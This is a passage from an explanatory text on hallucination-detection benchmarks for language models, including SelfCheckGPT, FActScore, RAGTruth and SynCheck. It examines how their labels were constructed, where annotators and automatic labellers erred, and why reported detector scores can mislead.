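|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's average word probabilities | 2023 | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 2023 | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ChatGPT as judge | 2023 | 93.4 | 67.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Llama 3.1 70B as judge | 2025 | 93.6 | not reported |
| FactSelfCheck, facts checked against text | 2025 | 92.5 | not reported |
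| Questions about key details, Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | 86 | not reported |
| Step-by-step judge, Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | 93.6 | 70.3 |
| Step-by-step judge, GPT-4o | 2025 | 94.1 | 75.0 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the best score in the table rose by 0.7 points for non-factual sentences and by 7.9 for factual ones. Reporting only the score for non-factual sentences can hide most of the difference between two detectors.

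Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots*, tested a detector that retrieves Wikipedia passages for each finished sentence and asks a language model whether they support it. Its AUC-PR on non-factual sentences was 92.3, almost the same as the 92.5 of SelfCheckGPT's entailment version. The two differed more in balanced accuracy, which depends on the classification threshold. The new detector scored 77.6% and SelfCheckGPT 70.6%.

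Some published scores are hard to interpret because the positive class is unclear. *KEA Explain* (2025) reports an area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) of 0.77 and calls the performance balanced. If the positive class is the hallucinated sentences, that is only four points above chance. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) reports an AUC-PR of only 42.7 for SelfCheckGPT with Llama 3.1 8B. That would be far below chance if the positive class were the non-factual sentences, but the AUROC was 0.670, so the positive class was almost certainly the factual sentences. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was about 0.5 with two other models. In that study, the detecting model wrote the comparison texts itself, with only four per sentence and about 35 tokens (word pieces) in each. Such texts may be poor evidence of what GPT-3 had learned.

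High scores on these biographies also don't carry over to other texts. Sawczyn and colleagues ran SelfCheckGPT on a second human-labeled set of answers to varied knowledge questions, where chance was 21.7. The version with an LLM judge scored 46.9 and the entailment version 32.6. Their own best detector scored 48.5.

### FActScore: from sentences to single facts

FActScore labels propositions, which Min and colleagues call atomic facts, instead of whole sentences, and counts how many of them Wikipedia supports. For a biography y,

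f(y) = supported propositions in y / all propositions in y,

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the biographies it agrees to write.

InstructGPT drafted the propositions for human labelling. One group of annotators corrected the drafts, splitting propositions in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Another group then labelled each proposition as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

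One labelled sentence lists three television programmes in which Ylona Garcia had supposedly appeared. It became eight propositions. Four were supported: that she had appeared on television, that she had appeared in *ASAP*, what those letters stand for, and that it is a TV show. Her appearances in the other two programmes were not supported, so the last two propositions, which described those programmes as TV shows, were irrelevant to her biography. Under the formula, the sentence scores 4/8, or 0.5.

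Counting irrelevant propositions makes a large difference to the FActScore. Min and colleagues say they should be removed from the biography, but the published scores match the formula only if the irrelevant propositions stay in the denominator. For PerplexityAI, 64.9% of the labels were "supported", 11.1% "not supported" and 14.8% "irrelevant", and refusals to answer made up the rest. Dividing 64.9% by 90.7%, the share of prompts that it answered, gives the published score of 71.5%. Without the irrelevant propositions, the score would be about 85%. PerplexityAI had many of them because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

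FActScore averages over the biographies a model writes, so each one counts equally, however many propositions it contains. Suppose a model writes one biography with 8 of 10 propositions supported and another with 10 of 40, and declines to write a third. Its FActScore is (0.80 + 0.25)/2 = 0.525, although only 18 of its 50 propositions, or 36%, are supported. The refusal doesn't lower the score, and neither would leaving out the most important event in a person's life. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

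The formula also assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether Wikipedia supports a proposition. Two annotators labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they are not comparable with the kappa values for WikiBio GPT-3. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable cases. For example, the annotators disagreed on whether producing one music video made Chadwick Boseman, best known as an actor, a "producer".

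### The automatic estimator

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the biography into propositions. For each one, a search model finds the five most relevant passages in the person's Wikipedia article, and a language model reads them and answers "True" or "False". One variant used ChatGPT to judge the propositions. Another used a small LLaMA model and a statistical check of how well each word of the proposition fits the text of Wikipedia, and accepted a proposition only if it passed both. The extra check helped when the model relied on its own assumptions instead of the passages. Without it, the LLaMA model accepted a claim that the architect Samuel Oboh was Nigerian, although the Wikipedia text described him as Canadian.

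No single variant of the estimator kept its error below two percentage points for all three generators, although that is the figure usually claimed. This error is the gap between the estimated and human scores for a whole model. The table also gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for finding individual unsupported propositions.

| Text written by | Human score | ChatGPT estimate | ChatGPT F1 | LLaMA estimate | LLaMA F1 |
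|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 47.6 | 87.5 | 41.1 | 83.2 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 65.1 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 70.5 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 72.3 | 65.8 | 61.6 | 53.3 |

For ChatGPT's biographies, the LLaMA variant came within 0.4 points of the human score but was clearly worse than the ChatGPT variant at finding the errors. Its score was close because its mistakes cancelled out: a program that wrongly accepts two propositions and wrongly rejects two others still gets the overall score exactly right. The ChatGPT variant made fewer mistakes, but most of them were accepting unsupported facts, so fewer of them cancelled out.

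Later versions of FActScore have the same strengths and weaknesses. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced the commercial models with open ones. On the human-labelled biographies, the scores from the open model Gemma differed from the three human scores by 6.3, 1.7 and 4.2 points. Across ten language models, the full system's scores correlated at over 0.99 with the original estimates, but GPT-4 scored 50.1 instead of 73.1. Such scores are useful for ranking models, but comparing individual scores from different versions is of little use.

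Researchers still use both the human labels and the method. *TriQua* (2026) tests its fact checker mainly on the FActScore biographies, because few other datasets have human labels for single facts. *It's All Training* (2026) applies the method to 500 Wikipedia subjects but has the judge choose between "supported", "contradicted" and "inconclusive", which separates conflicting from baseless content. It also calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole subjects instead of single facts. Facts about the same subject tend to be right or wrong together, so treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

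### Turning biographies into a faithfulness test

Both datasets measure factuality rather than faithfulness. GPT-3, InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote the biographies from only a name and their training, so they had no source to be faithful to. PerplexityAI searched the web, but Min and colleagues checked its biographies against Wikipedia regardless of which pages it had retrieved. FActScore resembles a faithfulness test because it names a source, but it uses Wikipedia as a proxy for the truth, and the generator may never have seen the article.

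Studies disagree about how well Wikipedia works as the reference for checking biographies. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about obscure people and found that three were true. One was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which was missing from Wikipedia. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, where they checked each biography against both web search results and the subject's Wikipedia article. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. Switching from web search to Wikipedia lowered the measured precision of models that wrote full-length biographies by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the training methods being compared.

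In a faithfulness test, by contrast, choosing the source is part of the task. Researchers would have to retrieve passages about each person, include them in the generator's input, and save them with the biography. Annotators would then judge every proposition against those passages alone. A mention of Wardere's memoir would be faithful if a retrieved passage named it and baseless otherwise, even though the title is correct. The SynCheck benchmark includes biographies with retrieved passages.

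If the detector is given the passages, the sentences also need new labels. Manakul and colleagues tried something similar when they replaced GPT-3's extra passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. With an LLM judge, the score for non-factual sentences barely moved, from 93.42 to 93.59, but the score for factual sentences rose from 67.09 to 73.11. On the harder test, which leaves out the wholly invented passages, the score rose from 53.19 to 65.26. A reference text clearly helps to find errors, but the labels still recorded whether sentences were true, so a detector lost points if it flagged a correct detail as unsupported because that paragraph didn't mention it.

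Some detectors would also need to change. If a model adds a well-known fact from memory every time it writes about a person, SelfCheckGPT will find the fact in all the new passages and give it a low suspicion score. That score is right in a test of factuality, but in a test of faithfulness it is a miss that a detector can avoid only by comparing the sentence with the retrieved text.

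## RAGTruth: human-marked errors in three kinds of text

Unlike the biography datasets, RAGTruth pairs each text with the source material from the model's prompt. Niu and colleagues' annotators judged each text against that material alone. They found errors in 7,664 of the 17,790 texts and marked 14,289 error spans in all.

### Three tasks and six models

The texts are responses to 2,965 inputs, which fall into three tasks:

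| Task | Inputs | Source in the prompt | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 989 | three passages retrieved for a question from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches | answer strictly from the passages, or reply that they are not enough |
| Data-to-text | 1,033 | the Yelp record of a restaurant or nightlife business, with up to three customer reviews | write an objective overview of 100 to 200 words and make nothing up |
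| Summarisation | 943 | a news article, 628 of them from the CNN/Daily Mail collection and 315 from a news platform | summarise within a word limit that depends on the article's length |

The Yelp records are in JSON, a format that lists named fields and values, such as "OutdoorSeating": true. Only the question task uses retrieved passages in the strict sense, since the other two give the model a record or an article.

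Niu and colleagues kept the material easy to annotate by choosing questions about daily life and reducing each business's attributes to eight, including parking, reservations, Wi-Fi and music. The sources average 381 words, far fewer than many working RAG systems put in a prompt.

Six models from 2023 each wrote one response to every input: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, and the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

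### How the annotators marked errors

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. They saw the source and all six responses on one page, marked the unfaithful spans and chose a type for each span. Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if their annotations differed considerably.

Niu and colleagues report agreement rates of 91.8% for responses and 78.8% for spans, without correcting either for chance. Two people who each marked 43% of responses at random, the rate in the corpus, would agree on about 51% of them. If the 91.8% is simple agreement, Cohen's kappa for responses is therefore roughly 0.83, which is high. Kappa for spans cannot be estimated without knowing how much two spans had to overlap to count as consistent.

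The four error types combine the distinction between conflicting and baseless content with a grade, evident or subtle. These examples are from the corpus:

| Type | Definition | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | directly contradicts the source | the reservations field is false | the restaurant takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | changes the meaning of something in the source | a reviewer struggled to find a table because the restaurant is always crowded | the restaurant is in a crowded area |
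| Evident baseless | invents a detail | the takeout field is true | customers can order takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless | adds an inference, an opinion or a common assumption | a recipe adds onions to mashed potatoes | the recipe adds cooked onions |

The line between the two grades is not sharp. Another example of subtle baseless content is a response that gives a bar's happy hour as 4 pm to 7 pm daily, when the review only called the happy hour amazing. Those hours seem just as invented as the delivery service. Separate counts of evident and subtle errors are therefore less dependable than the total count.

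### Two disputed rules

Niu and colleagues expected some users to disagree with two of their labelling rules, so they tagged the affected spans. Anyone who prefers a more lenient rule can remove the tagged spans and recalculate the labels.

The first is the rule that a true detail still counts as baseless if the source does not support it. Spans that are probably true get the tag *implicit_true*. Under a more lenient rule, a summary would count as faithful if its only error was correctly naming a police officer whom the article does not name. The tag applies to 1,928 spans, or 13.5% of the total. It is much more common in answers to questions (28.9% of spans) than in business descriptions (9.8%) or summaries (8.4%), perhaps because models learn a good deal about everyday topics in training.

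The second rule covers empty fields in the Yelp records. A field can be true, false or null, and some models treated null as "no". Suppose a description states that a bar has no outdoor seating. The label depends on the field:

| Outdoor seating field | Label under the RAGTruth rule | Label if null means "no" |
|---|---|---|
| false | faithful | faithful |
| true | evident conflict | evident conflict |
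| null | evident baseless, tagged *due_to_null* | faithful |

Niu and colleagues reasoned that null must mean the value is unknown, since the records normally express a negative with "False" or "No". They explained this convention in their prompts for LLM judges, but not in the prompt for the models that wrote the descriptions.

The null rule accounts for 1,642 spans, or 17.7% of those in business descriptions, and it matters most for GPT-4. Under the published labels, GPT-4 made errors in 290 of its 1,033 descriptions (28.1%) and GPT-3.5 in 272 (26.3%). But 209 of GPT-4's 354 error spans have the null tag. Removing them leaves 145 spans, so at most 145 descriptions (14.0%) would contain an error. GPT-3.5 has only 69 tagged spans, so at least 203 of its descriptions (19.7%) would still contain one. Dropping the null-tagged spans therefore makes GPT-4 look more faithful than GPT-3.5 on this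 task, which reverses their order under the published labels.

### Error rates by task and model

The table gives the share of responses with at least one marked span, calculated from Niu and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 28.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% |
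| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% |
| All six | 29.1% | 68.6% | 29.8% |

Business descriptions contain 65% of the marked spans. Niu and colleagues say many of these errors occur because models handle the JSON data inconsistently, especially times and attributes. Larger Llama 2 models made fewer errors in answers and summaries, but not consistently fewer in descriptions.

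Longer responses tended to contain more errors. The length of the source mattered only for summaries, which averaged 0.29 error spans for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third. Errors in answers and summaries were more common towards the end, while descriptions had relatively more in the first half, where the models often listed the business's attributes.

### The original detection results

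Niu and colleagues set aside 150 inputs from each task for the detection tests, with 2,700 responses in total. They prompted GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo to list the unfaithful spans in each response, and they fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to do the same on the 15,090 responses outside the test set. They also ran SelfCheckGPT with three extra responses per prompt, and a method in which one language model cross-examines another.

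| Detector | Precision, responses | Recall, responses | F1, responses | F1, spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo as judge | 37.1 | 92.3 | 52.9 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo as judge | 46.9 | 97.9 | 63.4 | 28.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 49.7 | 71.9 | 58.8 | not tested |
| Cross-examination | 36.2 | 77.8 | 49.4 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | 76.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 52.7 |

Overall, GPT-4-turbo caught nearly every bad response, but more than half of its flags were false alarms according to the annotators. On business descriptions, its recall was 100% and its precision 64.3%. A program that flagged every description would also have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of descriptions with errors, which is 68.6% in the whole corpus. GPT-4-turbo therefore probably did little to separate good descriptions from bad ones.

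The span score compares the characters a detector marks with those the annotators marked. In the earlier lighthouse answer, the only error was "tickets cost £6", which takes up 15 of the sentence's 72 characters. A detector that marked the whole sentence would have found the right sentence, with a recall of 100%, but its precision would be 15/72, or 21%, and its F1 only 34%. A low span score can therefore come from imprecise boundaries as well as from missed errors or false alarms.

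Fine-tuning gave a much smaller model the best scores in the table. Some of that advantage may come from learning the annotators' conventions, which the prompted judges had to infer from a short description. The fine-tuned model was weakest on summaries, catching only 54.9% of those with errors.

Niu and colleagues also used it to choose between two responses to the same input, one by Llama 2 7B and one by Mistral 7B. A random choice was unfaithful 52.4% of the time. Taking the response with fewer detected spans reduced this to 41.1%, and accepting only responses with no detected spans reduced it to 19.3%. The last figure covers 328 of the 450 inputs, because neither response passed for the other 122. Those inputs were probably harder than average, so leaving them out accounts for some of the improvement.

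### Errors the annotators missed

Two re-annotations suggest that the original labels miss many errors. The first, Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus*, covers 408 answers and summaries from the test set. According to *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators reviewed the texts independently, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

That tenfold increase is unlikely to hold for the whole corpus, because the 408 texts originally averaged only 0.21 error spans each, about half the average for answers and summaries. Some of the increase could also come from dividing errors into smaller spans.

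Yu and colleagues relabelled nearly the whole test set, 2,675 responses, and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original annotation. They first had a language model judge every response. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,546 responses where the model disagreed with the original annotation, and settled their own differences by discussion. The team kept the other labels after checking a random 70, of which over 98% were correct.

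This procedure would miss any error that both the language model and the original annotators overlooked. The reviewers were also developing their own language-model detector, whose scores depend on the new labels. But both re-annotations point in the same direction, as does a smaller check in *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025), which used GPT-5 to sort 100 of its detector's apparent mistakes by cause. GPT-5 attributed 32% of the false alarms and 16% of the misses to incorrect labels.

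Missing labels distort the comparison between detectors. If a judge flags an error that the annotators overlooked, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm, which partly explains the low precision of the prompted judges in 2024. LettuceDetect, a small model trained on the same RAGTruth labels, seems to have learned to mark errors as sparingly as the original annotators did. On the 408 relabelled texts, it had a precision of 0.921 but a recall of only 0.233. Yu and colleagues' detector, which breaks a response into propositions and checks each against the source, had a precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.718.

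### Scores that come from recognising the task

Combining the three tasks creates another problem because their error rates differ so much. A detector can do well on the combined set by recognising business descriptions, without finding any errors in them.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, showed this with a rule that flags every business description and passes everything else. The test set has 450 responses by Llama 2 7B. Errors appear in 123 of the 150 descriptions and 103 of the 300 answers and summaries. The rule therefore catches 123 of the 226 bad responses (54.4%) and passes 197 of the 224 good ones (87.9%). Its AUROC, the average of these two rates, is 0.712.

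They compared the rule with the detector from *ReDeEP* (2024), which estimates how much a model relied on its source and how much on knowledge stored in its weights. ReDeEP's AUROC on the same responses was 0.732, hardly better than the rule's. On individual tasks, it was 0.636 for answers, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395, worse than chance, for descriptions.

The same caution applies to LUMINA, which develops this idea further. LUMINA measures reliance on the source by replacing the retrieved documents with random ones and comparing the model's predictions for each next word. It measures reliance on stored knowledge by how late in the model's layers the prediction settles. The score for a response is the average over its words. The last two columns of the table are from Yeh and colleagues. The rule's other scores are calculated from the published error rates in the same way as the 0.712.

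| Model that wrote the responses | Rule: flag every description | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.809 | 0.806 | 0.857 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.728 | 0.750 | 0.745 |

(RAGTruth has no responses by Llama 3 8B. The developers of ReDeEP added them and had three annotators label each one as a whole, without spans.)

LUMINA has a higher AUROC than the rule in every row, but by only 0.017 to 0.053. The table cannot show how much of LUMINA's AUROC comes from finding errors and how much from the tasks having different typical scores. Yeh and colleagues noticed that summaries tended to get low suspicion scores even when they contained errors, and suggest evaluating each task separately. Niu and colleagues had already reported each task separately, so the problem is how later studies used the corpus.

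Dubanowska and colleagues also tested whether detectors trained on RAGTruth work on other datasets. A simple classifier using the internal activations of Llama 2 7B had an AUROC of 0.795 on RAGTruth but 0.514 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The SQuAD test is probably harsher than it looks, because its labels recorded whether an answer matched a reference answer, which is not quite the same as faithfulness.

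The link between faithfulness and similarity to the retrieved passages may even reverse depending on which model wrote the answer. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how closely the sentences of RAGTruth answers resembled the passages. Unfaithful Llama 2 answers resembled the passages less than faithful ones did, as expected, but unfaithful GPT-4 answers resembled them more. The GPT-4 result is weak evidence, because at GPT-4's error rate only about six of its 146 test answers would be unfaithful.

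### Recent scores and what they measure

Most of these studies give each response a single label, counting it as unfaithful if it contains even one marked span of any type. Some detectors check smaller units but are still evaluated only on whole responses. For example, the detector in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checks individual names, numbers and noun phrases against the source, then judges the response by the most suspect one.

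*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) is among the few papers to use the spans directly. Its detector runs an open model over the response twice, once with the retrieved passages and once without them, and compares the model's internal representations of each token. A trained classifier turns the differences into suspicion scores, and a final step smooths the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get similar ones.

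| Detector | Part of RAGTruth | Unit scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMINA (2025) | three tasks combined | response | AUROC 0.745 to 0.857 |
| Entity verification (2026) | tasks not reported separately | response | AUROC 0.817 to 0.879 |
| CORTEX (2026) | questions only | response | AUROC 0.891 to 0.908 |
| CORTEX (2026) | questions only | token | AUROC 0.924 to 0.937 |
| RT4CHART (2026) | relabelled test set | response | F1 84.5 |
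| RT4CHART (2026) | relabelled test set | character | F1 47.5 |

These figures should not be read as a ranking, because they come from different texts, labels, units and measures. Changing the unit alone can change which detector scores higher. With internal signals from Llama 3.1 8B, CORTEX scored 0.928 on tokens and its closest rival, RAGLens, scored 0.895, but on whole responses RAGLens scored slightly higher, at 0.901 to 0.896.

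AUROC also makes token-level detection look easier than it is. Unfaithful tokens are rare. They make up roughly 5% of tokens, judging by the average precision of a detector that ranked them at about chance level. CORTEX's average precision (another name for the AUC-PR described earlier) was between 0.55 and 0.59. When Furumai and colleagues removed the smoothing step and one set of features from the Qwen3 8B version, AUROC fell only from 0.937 to 0.907, but average precision fell from 0.594 to 0.473.

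F1 scores also depend on how researchers combine the tasks. The fine-tuned Llama 2 13B scored 78.7 when Niu and colleagues pooled all the test responses. In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026) averaged the same model's scores for the three tasks and got 71.8. The average is lower because it gives more weight to the two harder tasks, question answering and summarization.

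On that average, Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted for a direct verdict scored 61.6. When Vukovic and colleagues had it first turn the source into a database and then query the database to check the response, it scored 71.3. The gain was largest for summaries (from 54.0 to 66.9) and answers (from 45.9 to 58.5), mainly because of fewer false alarms. RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned detector based on Llama 3 8B, had the highest average at 78.0. All of these scores use the original labels, whose gaps count against detectors that flag more. (Chen and colleagues have since re-tested LLM judges on the corpus.)

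The response-level results don't measure how well a detector finds the bad sentence in a response. Comparable sentence-level results require a label for every sentence. These labels can be derived from the spans, and the SynCheck benchmark uses labels converted this way.

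## The SynCheck benchmark: how six tasks received sentence labels

Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, built the SynCheck benchmark from two existing resources. RAGTruth supplied answers in which people had marked the unfaithful spans. FActScore supplied names for new biographies, and other models then labelled those biographies.

The benchmark has six tasks and uses answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. Its test sets contain 10,668 sentences. The labels for 6,074 of them come from RAGTruth's human annotators, and those for the other 4,594 come from an automatic procedure.

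### The six tasks

The question answering, summarisation and data-to-text tasks come from RAGTruth. Wu and colleagues kept its sources, answers and split between training and test inputs. For the three biography tasks, they generated new answers, with the model always choosing the most probable next token.

| Biography set | People | Passages in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FS | 500 names from FActScore | retrieved for that person |
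| F-100 | 100 famous names suggested by ChatGPT | ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved for that person |
| F-100-anti | the same 100 names | ten paragraphs retrieved for someone else, with the name replaced |

To find the paragraphs for F-100, they searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia with BM25, a keyword-matching method, using the query "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name. Models know a great deal about the people in F-100 and may add facts from memory that the paragraphs don't contain. The 100 names refer to only 97 people, because Gandhi, Mozart and Van Gogh each appear twice under slightly different names.

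### How F-100-anti swaps identities

F-100-anti makes the conflict between memory and source much sharper. For each name, Wu and colleagues took the paragraphs retrieved for another person on the list and replaced that person's name throughout. Suppose they gave Marie Curie the paragraphs about the sprinter Usain Bolt. A short passage might then change like this:

> Before: Usain Bolt is a retired Jamaican sprinter. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at three Olympic Games.
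>
> After: Marie Curie is a retired Jamaican sprinter. Marie Curie won the 100 metres at three Olympic Games.

The model has to write Marie Curie's biography from the second version.

| Sentence in the answer | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie is a retired Jamaican sprinter. | yes | no |
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | no | yes |
| Marie Curie won the 100 metres at five Olympic Games. | no | no |

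A faithful biography therefore has to contradict what the model learned in training. A detector that relied on what it had learned about Marie Curie would wrongly flag the sentence about sprinting and wrongly pass the one about Nobel Prizes.

The situation is artificial, and the labelling procedure would probably count a sensible response to it as unfaithful. For example, a model might reply that the passages seem to describe somebody else. That would help a real user, but the passages don't support it.

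The replacement may also be incomplete, because Wikipedia paragraphs often refer to a person by surname or pronoun, and Wu and colleagues do not explain how they handled these. If they replaced only the full name, the passage about Marie Curie would still contain "Bolt" and "he", and it would be unclear whether the passage described one person or two.

### From marked spans to sentence labels

Wu and colleagues split every answer into sentences with NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit. In the three RAGTruth tasks, a sentence is unfaithful if it contains a marked span or lies inside one. If the sentence runs from character a to character b of the answer, and the span from u to v, the rule is

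(a ≤ u and v ≤ b) or (u ≤ a and b ≤ v).

Take this sentence from the earlier lighthouse example:

> The keeper's cottage is open from May to September, and tickets cost £6.

The sentence is 72 characters long. An annotator marks the ticket price, characters 57 to 71, as unsupported. This span lies within the sentence, so the sentence is unfaithful.

The rule can fail when a span crosses a sentence boundary. Suppose the next sentence of the answer, in characters 74 to 91, is "Children pay half.", which the source doesn't support either. An annotator could mark the two errors separately or draw one span across both.

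| What the annotator marks | Label for the ticket sentence | Label for the children's price |
|---|---|---|
| two spans, 57–71 and 74–90 | unfaithful | unfaithful |
| one span, 57–91 | faithful | unfaithful |
| one span, 57–90 | faithful | faithful |

In the second row, the span starts partway through the ticket sentence and ends after it, so neither contains the other. In the third row, the annotator left out only the final full stop, but that means the second sentence isn't entirely inside the span. Both sentences count as faithful, although a person marked errors in both. Flagging any sentence that overlaps a span would avoid this problem, but it could also flag a faithful sentence if a span ran one character too far.

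The conversion also keeps the decisions that Niu and colleagues expected some users to dispute. In Llama 2 7B's answers, Niu and colleagues tagged 24.9% of the question-answering spans as probably true and attributed 13.0% of the business-description spans to empty fields in the record. For Mistral, the figures are 27.6% and 19.8%. A sentence whose only fault is one of these spans counts as unfaithful in the SynCheck benchmark, just like a sentence that contradicts its source.

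### From propositions to sentence labels

No one had marked errors in the new biographies, so Wu and colleagues labelled them in three steps:

1. A model called the Propositionizer splits the biography into propositions.
2. An entailment model, which they call AutoAIS, judges whether the retrieved passages support each proposition.
3. Each proposition that fails is matched to one sentence, which becomes unfaithful. All the remaining sentences are faithful.

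The Propositionizer comes from *Dense X Retrieval* (2023) and is a version of the language model Flan-T5-Large fine-tuned on 42,857 examples written by GPT-4. It writes each proposition to make sense alone, which usually means replacing a pronoun with a name. Its propositions reached an F1 score of 0.822 against reference propositions, with partial credit for similar wording.

That rewriting makes the third step harder. Wu and colleagues match a failed proposition p to the sentence s with the highest token recall:

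recall(p, s) = tokens of p that appear in s / all tokens of p.

Here is the lighthouse answer again, with one more unsupported sentence at the end:

> Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1874 and is 31 metres tall. The keeper's cottage is open from May to September, and tickets cost £6. Visitors cannot climb the tower. It is white.

Suppose the first step produces the two propositions below, among others, and AutoAIS correctly rejects both. The table shows the number of matching words, ignoring capitalization.

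| Failed proposition | "Harrow Point lighthouse opened…" | "The keeper's cottage…" | "It is white." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets to Harrow Point lighthouse cost £6. | 3/7 | 4/7 | 0/7 |
| Harrow Point lighthouse is white. | 4/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |

The proposition about the ticket price goes to the right sentence, but only by one word, the "to" in "May to September". The proposition about the colour goes to the opening sentence instead of "It is white.", because the opening sentence contains the lighthouse's full name and the word "is". Although the verdict on the colour proposition is correct, both sentences get the wrong label: the opening sentence becomes unfaithful even though the source supports everything in it, and "It is white." becomes faithful.

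Biographies are prone to this kind of mistake because they usually give the full name in the first sentence and then switch to "he" or "she". In one answer from the benchmark, about the Chilean socialite Blanca Errázuriz, a sentence says that she was known for her beauty, whereas the source uses that word about her mother. If the Propositionizer turned this sentence into "Blanca Errázuriz was known for her beauty", five of the seven words would appear in the right sentence, but five would also appear in a later one, which begins "Errázuriz was also known for her friendship with Rudolph Valentino". Both sentences would have the same token recall, so choosing between them would require another criterion.

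Errors can enter at the first step too. If the Propositionizer leaves out an unsupported claim, AutoAIS doesn't check it, and the sentence can still be labeled faithful. Wu and colleagues report that a small human inspection found the mapping generally correct, but they don't say how many sentences were inspected or how many mistakes were found.

### How reliable is AutoAIS?

AutoAIS imitates a human test called AIS, short for "attributable to identified sources". In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), five annotators judged each machine-written text against its source. In *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), Bohnet, Tran and colleagues asked raters whether they could understand all the information in an answer and whether the source fully supported it. An answer passed if both replies were yes.

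*RARR* (2022) introduced the automatic version, which replaces the raters with an entailment model. Wu and colleagues used the 11-billion-parameter T5 model that Honovich and colleagues released with the TRUE collection. Its training data included the general entailment datasets SNLI and MNLI, the science dataset SciTail, and the FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS datasets described earlier. Bohnet and colleagues counted a statement as supported if the model gave entailment a probability of at least 0.5.

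Bohnet and colleagues also had five people rate each system's answers to 1,000 questions, then compared the ratings with AutoAIS scores. The correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.96 across systems, but it was much lower for individual questions and varied from system to system. They therefore considered AutoAIS suitable for comparing systems during development but warned against relying closely on its individual scores, which the biography labels depend on.

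Studies have found mistakes in both directions. In *RARR*, AutoAIS tended to accept some sentences that people considered unsupported. *ExpertQA* (2023), which used answers to questions written by experts, found that the same T5 model identified supported claims with high precision but low recall, rejecting many that people accepted. The model needed evidence for every part of a claim, while people filled small gaps with common knowledge. A strict reading is arguably closer to the definition of faithfulness used for RAGTruth, but it would make the biographies look less faithful than the same human annotators might have judged them.

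The model was still a reasonable choice in 2024. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) compared it with TrueTeacher, a newer entailment model meant to improve on it, and found that the older model agreed more closely with human judgements.

Newer checkers have similar weaknesses. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five of them, though not the T5 model, on 11 human-labelled datasets. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported statements that shared the most wording with the source. They also tended to reject supported statements that paraphrased the source heavily. If AutoAIS behaves the same way, it may miss the error in a biography sentence that copies a passage but changes one date, and may penalise a model for paraphrasing.

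Long sources also cause a problem because some checkers can read only a limited amount of text. Their users split the source into chunks and accept a statement if any single chunk supports it, so a statement that combines facts from two chunks fails. When Godbole and Jia limited a checker that could read whole documents to 500-token chunks, it accepted an average of 6% fewer statements among those with longer sources. They name the TRUE model as one that needs chunks. The sources in the biography tasks average between 35 and 52 sentences, and Wu and colleagues do not specify whether AutoAIS read all the passages together.

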